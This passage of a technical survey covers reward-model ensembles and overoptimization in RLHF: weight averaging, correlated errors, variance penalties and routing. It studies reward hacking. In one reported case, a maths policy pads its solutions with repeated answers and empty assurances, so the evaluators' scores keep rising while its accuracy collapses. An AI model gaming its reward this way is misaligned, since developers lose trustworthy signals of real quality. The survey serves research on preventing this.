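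They first tested best-of-n with two policies. One generated 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and the other generated 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. A larger reward model, which was 80.1% accurate on the same comparisons, then scored the chosen summaries. Summaries chosen with two-member WARM scored higher than those chosen by averaging the same two models' scores, and those chosen with six-member WARM scored higher still. In direct comparisons, PaLM-L, a much larger language model, preferred summaries chosen with WARM to random ones up to 92.5% of the time.

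In reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores rose and then collapsed, the usual pattern of overoptimization. They collapsed early with single reward models and with the two-member score average. With WARM, they rose higher and fell later. Adding members to WARM delayed the fall further, but going from six to ten did not raise the peak, possibly because the extra four were the least accurate.

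The most quoted result is a 79.4% win rate, as judged by PaLM-L, for summaries from a policy trained for 3,500 steps on six-member WARM over those from a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model. This result shows that six reward models with averaged weights can guide a policy much better than one, but the comparison didn't include averaged scores, so it isn't evidence that averaging weights is better than averaging scores.

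Weight averaging did better than score averaging in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning when each combined two models, which is the only comparison with equal numbers. Averaging the scores of six models might have closed some or all of the gap. PaLM-L also labeled the reward models' training data, so it would probably miss any mistakes they learned from it. All of these results come from one task and from members that share the same pretraining, although score averaging could have used more varied members.

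### Merging since WARM

Developers often choose weight averaging because it takes less compute than averaging scores. Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, timed reward models of about 1.1 billion parameters. A single model took 382 milliseconds to score a batch of 32 answers, and an ensemble of four took 1,544 milliseconds. A merged model takes as long as a single model because it is the same size.

Fu and Xue's own method merges parts of one network instead of separately trained networks. It starts from a fine-tuned language model and makes eight copies, called experts, of certain layers. One expert processes every token, and a small router chooses two, four or six of the other seven. After training this larger network on human comparisons, they average the experts' weights to get a normal-sized reward model. The always-active expert counts for 75% of the average, and a short extra training phase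 on 1,000 comparisons determines how to divide the rest among the other seven.

Fu and Xue compared this with a mean of four reward models' scores and with a three-member version of WARM. They trained a policy on each and had a reward model with 13 billion parameters score its answers. The versions that used four or six experts per token generally scored higher than both alternatives. A direct comparison of answers was less clear. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, compared the new policies with the one trained on the mean score:

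| Experts chosen per token | Wins against mean score | Ties | Losses |
|--|--|--|--|
| 4 | 11.8% | 71.1% | 17.1% |
| 6 | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |

The four-expert version did slightly worse than the plain mean of scores, and the six-expert version did slightly better. The reward models were weak. On comparisons of helpful answers, a single model agreed with people only 44.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The mean of four models' scores agreed 55.0% of the time, and the six-expert version 57.6%. Merging also didn't prevent overoptimization. With six merged experts, the 13-billion-parameter model's scores peaked and then fell, but they generally kept rising when Fu and Xue left the experts unmerged.

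*Merge and Guide* (2025) compares the two kinds of average for value models, which steer a language model while it writes. Each value model represents a different goal, and a user can choose how to balance them. For a trade-off involving harmlessness, averaging the weights gave almost the same results as averaging the predictions. Averaging the weights did better in one comparison involving summaries and slightly worse in one involving humour. In these tests, it seems to approximate averaging the predictions with less computation, much as it did for reward models trained on clean labels.

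Developers can also merge policies trained without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy directly on human comparisons, and the resulting policy implies a reward for every answer. Ramé and colleagues note that averaging the weights of such policies is equivalent in theory to averaging reward models. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) merges such policies over repeated rounds of training and treats choosing each policy's share as the main difficulty. A poorly chosen share is harder to diagnose after merging than in a score average, because the merged network returns only one result and no longer shows each member's separate result.

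## Which errors survive averaging when a policy seeks high scores

In the tests by Eisenstein and colleagues, averages did better when their members disagreed more. An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived for networks that estimate a number explains why:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − disagreement.

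Disagreement here is the variance of the members' estimates around their mean. Each member's error is its difference from the mean plus the mean's error. Squaring this sum and averaging over the members gives the disagreement plus the mean's squared error. The cross term drops out because the differences from the mean add up to zero.

In a constructed example, an answer's true quality is 1, and three reward models score it 2, 1.4 and 0.2. Their squared errors average 0.6, and their disagreement, measured as the variance of the scores, is 0.56. The mean score is 1.2, so its squared error is 0.04, which equals the average squared error minus the variance. Real scores contain arbitrary offsets, but these cancel when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, and the same identity holds for that difference.

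For a given average error, more disagreement among the models makes their mean score more accurate. Adding a bad model may not make the mean more accurate, because it raises the average error as well as the disagreement.

Models can agree closely and still be wrong. If three models score the same answer 1.9, 2 and 2.1, the variance of their scores is below 0.01, but their mean can still be off by a full point. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that large disagreement always means a large average error across the models, but small disagreement doesn't guarantee a small one.

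### Correlated errors

Suppose J members make errors that average zero over the possible answers, each with variance σ², and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the summed errors consists of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean's error:

σ²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

With σ = 1, it takes these values:

| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
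|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.525 | 0.905 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the variance never falls below 0.5, however many members a developer adds. The effective number of members, J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), is the number of independent members whose mean would be equally accurate. Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, and a thousand to slightly less than two.

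Measured correlations between models' errors are high. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority vote of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

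The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. On 1,000 comparisons from RewardBench, where the task is closer to what reward models do, the correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 1.99. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of these comparisons and the best single model on 95.5%, but a developer would need correct labels to identify that model.

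Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from two different families. Using only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same tendency among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. On another leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different developers, so choosing more accurate models to average may not make their errors more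 independent.

These measurements come from language models answering questions or casting votes, and reward models trained on comparisons might have different correlations. Still, they suggest that the usual problem with a varied ensemble is that its members' errors are too similar.

### Shared errors leave no trace in the scores

Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u of its own. If these parts are independent,

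variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J,

expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J · Var(u).

With five members, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, both parts have a variance of 0.5. The mean's error has a variance of 0.6, and the expected disagreement is 0.4. At ρ = 0, the error variance falls to 0.2 and the expected disagreement rises to 0.8. Disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging removes, so the mean can be very accurate even when disagreement is high.

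Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that the models share. Suppose five reward models all score a long answer one point above a short one. The long answer may really be one point better, or the two may be equally good and all five models overrate the long one by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, and so is anything a developer could calculate from them. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer, or a further assumption about the errors.

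If a developer measures the members' errors against a stronger model's scores, the stronger model's mistakes appear in every member's measured error and look exactly like a mistake the members share. For example, if the error of the members' mean score has a true variance of 0.6, and the stronger model's mistakes are independent of that error with variance 0.3, the measured variance would be 0.9. The measured disagreement among the members would stay the same.

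Using two outside measures solves this in principle. The developer calculates the members' errors against each measure and takes the covariance between the two sets of results. The measures' own mistakes drop out if they are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors. In practice, the two measures may not even be positively correlated. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out models from different families and found that their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

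### Picking the highest of many scores

An average with small errors can still mislead a policy that searches for high scores, because the answer with the highest score tends to be one that the mean overrates. Let v be the variance of the mean's error, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that the mean overstates the chosen answer's quality by at most

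√(2v log n)

on average, apart from any offset common to all answers to the prompt. The proof bounds the largest of n errors, since the chosen answer's error can't exceed it. For 32 answers, the limit is 1.18 points if v = 0.2 and 2.04 if v = 0.6. For 1,000 answers, the limits rise to 1.66 and 2.88. Searching harder increases the possible overstatement slowly, but adding members with a correlation of 0.5 can't bring v below 0.5 to compensate.

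The limit on the loss of true quality, compared with the best of the n answers, is twice the limit on the overstatement, and it is very loose. In simulations with normally distributed errors and 120 combinations of number of members, correlation and n, the average loss never exceeded 12% of its limit, while the average overstatement reached 56% of its limit.

Afrin and Shihab then tested five real judges on school maths problems from GSM8K, where a program can check the answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and they compared rules for choosing one of them on 120 test problems. Picking the answer with the highest mean score was correct on 12 problems, and using only the judge that had done best on separate data was correct on 9. Of four more elaborate rules, three were correct on 13 problems, including using the lowest score and penalising disagreement, and the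 fourth was correct on 11. None of these differences from the mean is statistically clear.

The mean score did slightly better than a single judge, by an average of 2.8 percentage points across the five judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The mean also overstated the quality of its choices less, but it still missed most of the available quality. The generator solved only 3% of items, and only 44 of the 120 test problems had any correct answer to choose, so the test provides little evidence about judges that compare mostly good answers.

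### Why true quality can fall

Wasted search doesn't by itself produce the rise and fall of overoptimization. In a constructed example, true quality and the mean's error are independent and normal, and quality has a variance of 1. With the best of 32 answers, the expected results are:

| Variance of the mean's error | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality |
|--|--|--|
| 1 (one member) | 2.93 | 1.46 |
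| 0.6 (five members, ρ = 0.5) | 2.62 | 1.64 |
| 0.2 (five members, ρ = 0) | 2.27 | 1.89 |

In each row, the true quality is the score divided by 1 + v. If v = 0.6, 62.5% of any gain in score is real, and this share stays the same however many answers the policy draws. More search therefore always improves the chosen answer, however correlated the members are. Gao, Schulman and Hilton made this argument for a single reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and concluded that something else must explain the falls in quality they had measured.

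Their experiment used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which they trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They chose this form after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding curve was d(α − β log d).

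The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. If, for example, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers to reach. Returning to zero would take about 200 billion, because KL divergence grows so slowly with n. A developer could therefore pass the peak without seeing quality fall back to where it started.

Gao and colleagues link β mostly to answers unlike the training data, and found that larger reward models had a smaller β. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, a reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Members that learned from the same comparisons may extrapolate in the same direction, as Eisenstein and colleagues' models did with lists. If they do, averaging does not remove this part of the curve.

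Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, give an exact condition for a fall. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes answers that outscore 99% of the rest. The expected quality of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du.

The weight n·u^(n−1) shifts towards the highest scores as n grows. With n = 64, the chosen answer comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. V(n) can decline only if Q declines somewhere. If Q declines only at the very highest scores, the reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changes.

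What happens at the top depends on how rare large errors are. If true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it, Gui and colleagues prove three results for very large n:

- With normal errors, quality approaches the best possible. Each further point of error is much rarer than the last, so an extreme score still needs real quality behind it.
- With Laplace errors, whose probability falls by the same factor for every extra point, quality levels off above the average.
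- With heavier tails, quality returns to that of a random answer. Once an error is huge, making it a point larger costs almost no probability, so the highest scores contain no information about quality.

When models' errors are heavy-tailed, the error in their average is too. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one extreme value is usually responsible. Likewise, a single model's extreme error can dominate the average. If the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³, averaging five independent models makes an extreme error of a given size 25 times rarer, but the chance still falls as 1/t³.

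Kwa and colleagues also prove that a drift penalty gives no protection in this case. A policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward by producing a few absurdly overrated answers slightly more often, which barely changes its KL divergence, while its true quality stays the same. They found that an open reward model with 7 billion parameters gave scores that looked roughly normally distributed across 16,000 texts from a chat model. This is some evidence that its errors are light-tailed, but their favourable result for light tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice.

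Normally distributed errors can also do harm if they are larger on bad answers. In a constructed example, half the answers are good, with a quality of 1 and errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rest are bad, with a quality of 0 and errors with a standard deviation of 2. Of the answers scoring above 1, 62% are good, so mild selection helps. Above 1.33, only half are good, the same as without selection, and above 4 nearly all are bad. With one reward model, a quarter of all answers score above 1.33. With the mean of five models whose errors are independent, only 7% do, so the policy can select more strongly before selection becomes harmful. If the five models make identical errors, the share stays at a quarter.

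Gui and colleagues found few such failures among real reward models. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, and the only clear declines were in code generation. In a separate test, they deliberately caused a decline by hiding the maths problem from a reward model and showing it only the answer. The share of correct choices peaked at 4 answers and was 6 percentage points lower at 256. The same model showed no clear decline when it was given the problem.

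*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis in which optimizing an imperfect proxy may improve quality steadily, raise it and then lower it, lower it at once, or lower it before improving it. In reinforcement learning, a policy may also stall. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes two kinds of harmful error. If the proxy scores a bad answer above the best one, maximizing the proxy can lower true quality. If it scores a bad answer above the policy's starting average but not above the best answer, the policy may linger near the bad answer and improve more slowly.

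Averaging can turn an error that makes a bad answer win into one that only delays training. Suppose all five models score the best answer 2, the policy's starting average is 0.5, and a bad answer gets 6 from one model and 0 from the other four. The bad answer's mean is 1.2, which is high enough to draw the policy toward it at first but lower than the best answer's 2. If all five models gave the bad answer 3, its mean would be 3 and it would still win.

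### What more members can achieve

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) study the policy that exactly maximizes an ensemble's mean reward minus the drift penalty. They treat each reward model as an independent draw from one training procedure, such as another run with a new seed, and let r̄ be the average reward over all the models that procedure could produce. They prove that as the number of members J increases, the policy's true quality converges to that of the policy that maximizes r̄ minus the same penalty, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J.

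A large ensemble is as good as the true reward if r̄ equals the true reward, but if r̄ is biased, the ensemble converges just as fast to the policy that the biased reward favours. The theorem holds however the members compute their scores, and disagreement among them affects only how many members are needed.

The 1/√J rate isn't enough to determine how large an ensemble has to be, because the constant in front of it can grow exponentially as the drift penalty weakens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't test ensembles experimentally, but their analysis of a single flawed reward shows why a weak penalty is risky. The ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales, where r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Errors in r are therefore exponentiated too, and a smaller λ amplifies them.

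In a constructed example, answers A and B start out equally likely. A is truly one point better, but the reward overrates B by two points, so B leads by one. The policy then produces B 2.7 times as often as A at λ = 1, and 148 times as often at λ = 0.2. If only one of five members makes this mistake, the mean overrates B by 0.4 points, and the policy produces A 20 times as often as B at λ = 0.2.

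Extra members also can't supply preferences that the comparisons don't contain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simple model in which each answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. They prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise true quality by no more than roughly

√min(log M, K),

up to constants. The upper limit applies to every policy that learns from the comparisons, however it uses them, so it covers the mean of any number of reward models fitted to the same data.

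To test the dependence on M, the number of comparisons, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained single reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each trained model, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers. When the labels contained no noise, a straight line in √log M explained 97 to 99% of the variation in this score, though log M fitted about as well for the smallest models. √log M grows by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The theory is much simpler than real training, where a comparison also teaches a model about similar answers and the language model already has knowledge of its own. Still, the theory suggests that averaging five reward models trained on one dataset can reduce the errors made in fitting that data but can't do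 much about errors caused by gaps in it.

### An average that kept rising while accuracy fell

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, describe a policy that found an error that averaging did not remove. They trained a 4-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K without showing it the correct answers. An evaluator received each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it assigned to "Yes". At first the policy served as its own evaluator. Accuracy rose from about 30% to above 90%, almost as fast as with rewards based on the true answers.

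With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic and no longer addressed the problem. They repeated the final answer many times or added empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the log-probabilities of four evaluators: the policy itself and fixed models from three other developers. This made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. The mean reward kept rising as accuracy fell, and the policy again found empty reasoning patterns that most of the evaluators scored highly.

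This is overoptimization, but conflict between the evaluators doesn't explain it well. When log-probabilities are averaged, a single very low score pulls the reward down sharply. If three evaluators put the chance of a correct answer at 99% and the fourth at 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had put it at 31%. A policy can therefore earn a high reward only with solutions that nearly all the evaluators score well. The training method also didn't divide by the standard deviation, so it didn't magnify the small differences left after opposing scores were averaged. And the collapse had already occurred with a single evaluator, where no such conflict was possible.

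Rentschler and Roberts found that showing a single evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems helped much more than adding three evaluators. With answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable through the long training run. With answers for 1%, it declined only slightly. They didn't combine known answers with the four-evaluator average. Maths problems also have definite answers to show an evaluator, which requests for helpful replies usually lack.

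## Using disagreement to lower the reward

An answer that every reward model scores 6 has the same mean as one with scores of 8, 8 and 2. Some developers trust the second answer less and lower its reward. The simplest way is to use the minimum, the lowest of the members' scores. Another is to subtract a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean − λ · variance.

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ controls how much disagreement lowers the reward. Earlier formulas used λ for the strength of the penalty on drifting from the starting policy, but here that strength is β.

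### Three answers under three rules

In a constructed example, three reward models score three answers:

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − λ · variance |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| A | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 8, 8, 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 − 8λ |
| C | 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the policy offers only A and B, the mean selects B and the minimum selects A. The variance penalty selects B when λ is below 0.125 and A when it is above. If C is also available, all three rules select it. Suppose C contains a false statement that all three models miss, and its true quality is 3. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty helps, because disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all make.

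Whether the penalty is right to reject B depends on why the third model gave it a 2. B might be a proof with a gap that only the third model detects, or a correct proof by an unusual method that the third model fails to recognize, in which case the penalty discards the better answer. The scores are identical in both cases. A penalty makes most sense when a policy is being heavily optimized for high scores, because optimization favours answers that some members overrate. However, it also consistently biases the reward against good answers of a kind that some members score badly.

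Unlike the mean, the variance-penalized reward is also non-monotonic, meaning that it can fall when a member's score rises. This happens when that score is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean. When λ is above 0.5, B's reward is below 2, so B ranks below an answer that all three models score 2, although no model scores that answer above B. The minimum never falls when a member's score rises, but the members' arbitrary offsets can change which answer has the highest minimum.

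### A simulation with flipped labels

Coste and colleagues tested all three rules in 2023, in what they describe as the first study of ensembles against overoptimization in language models. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as a stand-in for the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people. They then trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on these labels.

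For best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers and reward models of 44 million parameters, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all reached a higher final true reward than a single model, by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, however, the mean still overoptimized, and the true reward of the chosen answers eventually fell. This didn't happen with the minimum or the variance penalty.

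The differences between the rules were larger in reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the final answers beat those obtained with a single reward model, according to the simulated true reward. All the reward models were trained on flipped labels, and λ was 0.5.

| Method and size of reward models | Mean | Variance penalty |
|--|--|--|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
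| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

With the smallest models, reinforcement learning on the mean score was no better than on a single model's score. This result comes closest to supporting the claim that averaging gives poor guidance, but averaging did no harm there. In the other four rows, the mean was clearly better than a single model.

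Without a drift penalty, policies trained on the minimum score or on the mean score penalized for disagreement still overoptimized, though less than the others. A drift penalty of 0.01 was enough to prevent this, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 0.2, which greatly reduced quality.

In Coste and colleagues' experiments with flipped labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times during training when the policy optimized the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean was therefore moving towards answers like B. Coste and colleagues think it was exploiting whichever member overrated an answer, which taking the mean doesn't prevent.

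The random flips favour ensembles, as do the swapped labels in the WARM experiments. The flips give the members no common mistake to learn, so answers like B occur more often than answers like C.

### Ensembles that share most of their parameters

Five separate reward models take five times the memory of one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compare three designs. If the body of the network has M parameters and the final scoring layer has L, then k members need:

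- k(M + L) parameters as separate models.
- M + kL if they share the body and have only their own scoring layers, or heads.
- M + kL + kA if each also has its own adapter of A parameters. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the body fixed and trains small additions to it.

Since L and A are tiny compared with M, the last two designs need only slightly more resources than a single model. But they may remove differences that make an ensemble useful. Heads on one body all use the same features, so if the body doesn't represent the gap in a proof, no head can lower the score because of it. Adapters let each member change the features slightly.

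In tests with three members and a 7-billion-parameter body, separate models and adapters did best in best-of-n, ahead of shared-body heads. Adapters also did better than heads in reinforcement learning. On a test of two-turn conversations, the policy trained with adapters scored 4.35 and the one trained with heads scored 4.20, but the standard errors were 0.12 and 0.10, so that gap could be chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean. This did about as well as the mean alone, so the advantage Coste and colleagues found for penalties is not universal.

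*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports a better result for heads. The researchers trained one policy on the minimum of three heads with a shared body and another on the minimum of three full models, each with 1.3 billion parameters. They used the score of a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. With a single reward model, true reward rose and then fell. Both ensembles avoided most of the fall and reached similar true rewards, although the heads needed one pass through the training data and the full models had three. In this test, the three heads differed enough for the minimum to work. The body was trained along with the heads rather than frozen.

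Adapters don't guarantee variety either. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that adapters with different random starting values gave unsatisfactory estimates of uncertainty, probably because they ended up too similar. To push the adapters apart, the paper added a training term that places all their parameters in one large matrix and rewards a high nuclear norm, which is low when the adapters repeat each other. This makes them disagree more, but the disagreement is only useful if it is greater on answers they get wrong.

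*RewardUQ* tested this more directly by giving each prediction a range based on the members' standard deviation. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two answers don't overlap, and a good ensemble is confident when it is right and not when it is wrong. No design performed best in every case. Heads on a frozen, general-purpose language model did worse than adapters, but they improved greatly when the frozen model had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons. The quality of the shared features seems to matter at least as much as whether they are shared. *RewardUQ* didn't use any of these ensembles to train a policy, so its results don't show which design best prevents overoptimization.

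### One formula behind the three rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like separate inventions, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all of them from one formula. They treat an answer's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution p. For an ensemble, p gives each member's score the same probability. An imaginary adversary can replace p with another distribution Q that favours low scores, but it pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The reward used in training is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

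r̃ = min over Q of [average reward under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)].

The best choice for the adversary is to multiply each score's probability by e^(−r/β) and rescale. Substituting this gives

r̃ = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

For answer B and β = 4.33, the adversary makes the score of 2 four times as likely as either 8. This lowers the average reward from 6 to 4. The adversary's penalty adds 1, for a total of 5, so B ties with A.

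When β is very large, any change to p costs too much, and r̃ approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, changes are almost free, and r̃ approaches the minimum. If the reward has a normal distribution, the formula becomes exactly the mean minus variance/(2β), which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, this is only an approximation. For answer B, the two compare as follows:

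| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|--|--|--|
| 10 | 5.58 | 5.60 |
| 4.33 | 5.00 | 5.08 |
| 1 | 3.09 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 2.11 | −34 |

The approximation is good when β is large, but when β is small it can turn scores of 8, 8 and 2 into −34, which no weighting of them can produce. The exact formula is cautious too, but it always stays between the minimum and the mean and, unlike the variance penalty, never falls when a member's score rises. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as the default for small ensembles, because the exact one is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. However, the variance is also hard to estimate, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five members.

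They also propose setting β equal to the weight on the drift penalty, so that developers have one fewer number to tune, though they say the two needn't match. In practice, the two could differ greatly. Coste and colleagues' best runs with a variance penalty used a drift penalty weight of 0.01. Setting β to 0.01 would give λ = 50, a hundred times the 0.5 they used. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ may partly correct for variances that don't match the real uncertainty.

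The adversary is an assumption, and one could instead assume the opposite. Hahami and colleagues derive an optimistic formula, β log(average of e^(r/β)), from a Bayesian argument about which answers are likely to be best. At β = 4.33, it raises B's reward to 6.75. We can tell from the derivations what each rule assumes about uncertainty, but not whether B is a flawed proof or an unusual one. Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments and only illustrate the formulas with an invented ensemble in which eight of ten members score an answer highly and two score it low.

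### Choosing one model for each comparison

If one member is right about B and the others are wrong, it would be best to use only that member. In *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, Wu and Lu (2025) try to predict which reward model to trust, partly because, they write, using several models in parallel "can introduce conflicting or noisy signals when the models disagree".

Their system, BayesianRouter, works with DPO, but a reward model instead of a person decides which answer in each pair is better. It chooses the model in two stages:

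1. Before training, the four reward models judge about 50,000 pairs with known human preferences. A small language model learns to predict from the prompt and both answers which reward model will be right.
2. During training, the router keeps an estimate of each model's usefulness for each kind of pair, along with its uncertainty. It draws a random value from each estimate, uses the model with the highest value, and updates that model's estimate afterwards. The randomness ensures that it keeps trying models it knows little about.

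Only one reward model has to run for each pair. Wu and Lu compared the resulting policies with several alternatives. The chat column shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to the starting model's, and the maths column shows accuracy on GSM8K.

| Source of the labels | Chat | Maths |
|--|--|--|
| Random model for each pair | 58.4% | 73.5% |
| Best single model | 61.9% | 74.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.8% | 74.2% |
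| All pairs, weighted by agreement | 61.7% | 74.3% |
| BayesianRouter | 63.2% | 75.7% |

The router came first on all five benchmarks. Majority voting beat a randomly chosen model on all five, even though the four models were built on different language models, so the results don't suggest that combining models produces a worse signal than using one. Majority voting did fall short of the best single model, as the mean score did in *CSPF*, but the best model for chat was not the best for maths. Wu and Lu didn't test a plain average of scores.

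Another way to penalize disagreement is to give less weight to pairs of answers on which the models disagree, instead of lowering one answer's reward. With four models, a three-to-one split gets 75% of the weight of a unanimous vote, and a tie gets 50%. This weighting helped slightly on four of the five benchmarks.

The router's lead over the best single model was much larger on familiar data. On new pairs from one of its training datasets, it chose a model with the right judgment 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the best single model and 83.2% for majority voting. On RewardBench 2, which it wasn't trained on, it scored 87.9%, compared with 87.7% for the best single model. Both tests left out pairs that all four models got wrong, where no router could help.

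The updates during training are meant to close this gap, but their feedback is indirect. The router treats a model as useful if the policy has a low training loss on that model's labels. A low loss means the policy already leans towards the label, but the label may be wrong. When Wu and Lu replayed the RewardBench 2 pairs with known labels, the updates raised accuracy only from 87.9% to 88.2%.

### Asking people about disputed answers

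A person could settle whether B is a flawed proof or an unusual one. This suggests having people label the answers on which the models disagree most, an old idea called query by committee. Disagreement then both lowers an answer's reward in training and makes the answer more valuable to label.

Using ensemble disagreement to choose which comparisons to label had helped in most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games on which an earlier team tried it. But Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no benefit for language. Their 417-million-parameter reward models learned to compare summaries of Reddit posts. For each new label, the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and requested the human judgment for the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the ensemble was not significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly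 chosen comparisons. Two other selection rules did no better.

Gleave and Irving trained a separate model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could measure each ensemble's error exactly and compare it with the members' disagreement. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42, which was the highest they found. Disagreement therefore explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. A penalty based on disagreement would often lower the reward of answers that the ensemble had scored correctly.

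Gleave and Irving blame the members' shared pretrained model, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this explanation. Ahmed and colleagues suggest instead that summarization is too narrow a task. Gleave and Irving also mention this possibility, and add that their method could only choose among existing pairs of summaries, while newly generated pairs might have been more informative.

In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) use new answers throughout. The current policy generates 20 answers to every prompt, and each reward model in an ensemble votes for the answer it scores highest. They measure disagreement by the entropy of the votes, which is zero if all the models choose the same answer and grows as the votes spread out. In each batch, a labeller handles the prompts with high entropy, and the ensemble's average prediction supplies the labels for the rest. The policy learns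 from both kinds of label, but the reward models learn only from the labeller's, so that they don't train on their own mistakes.

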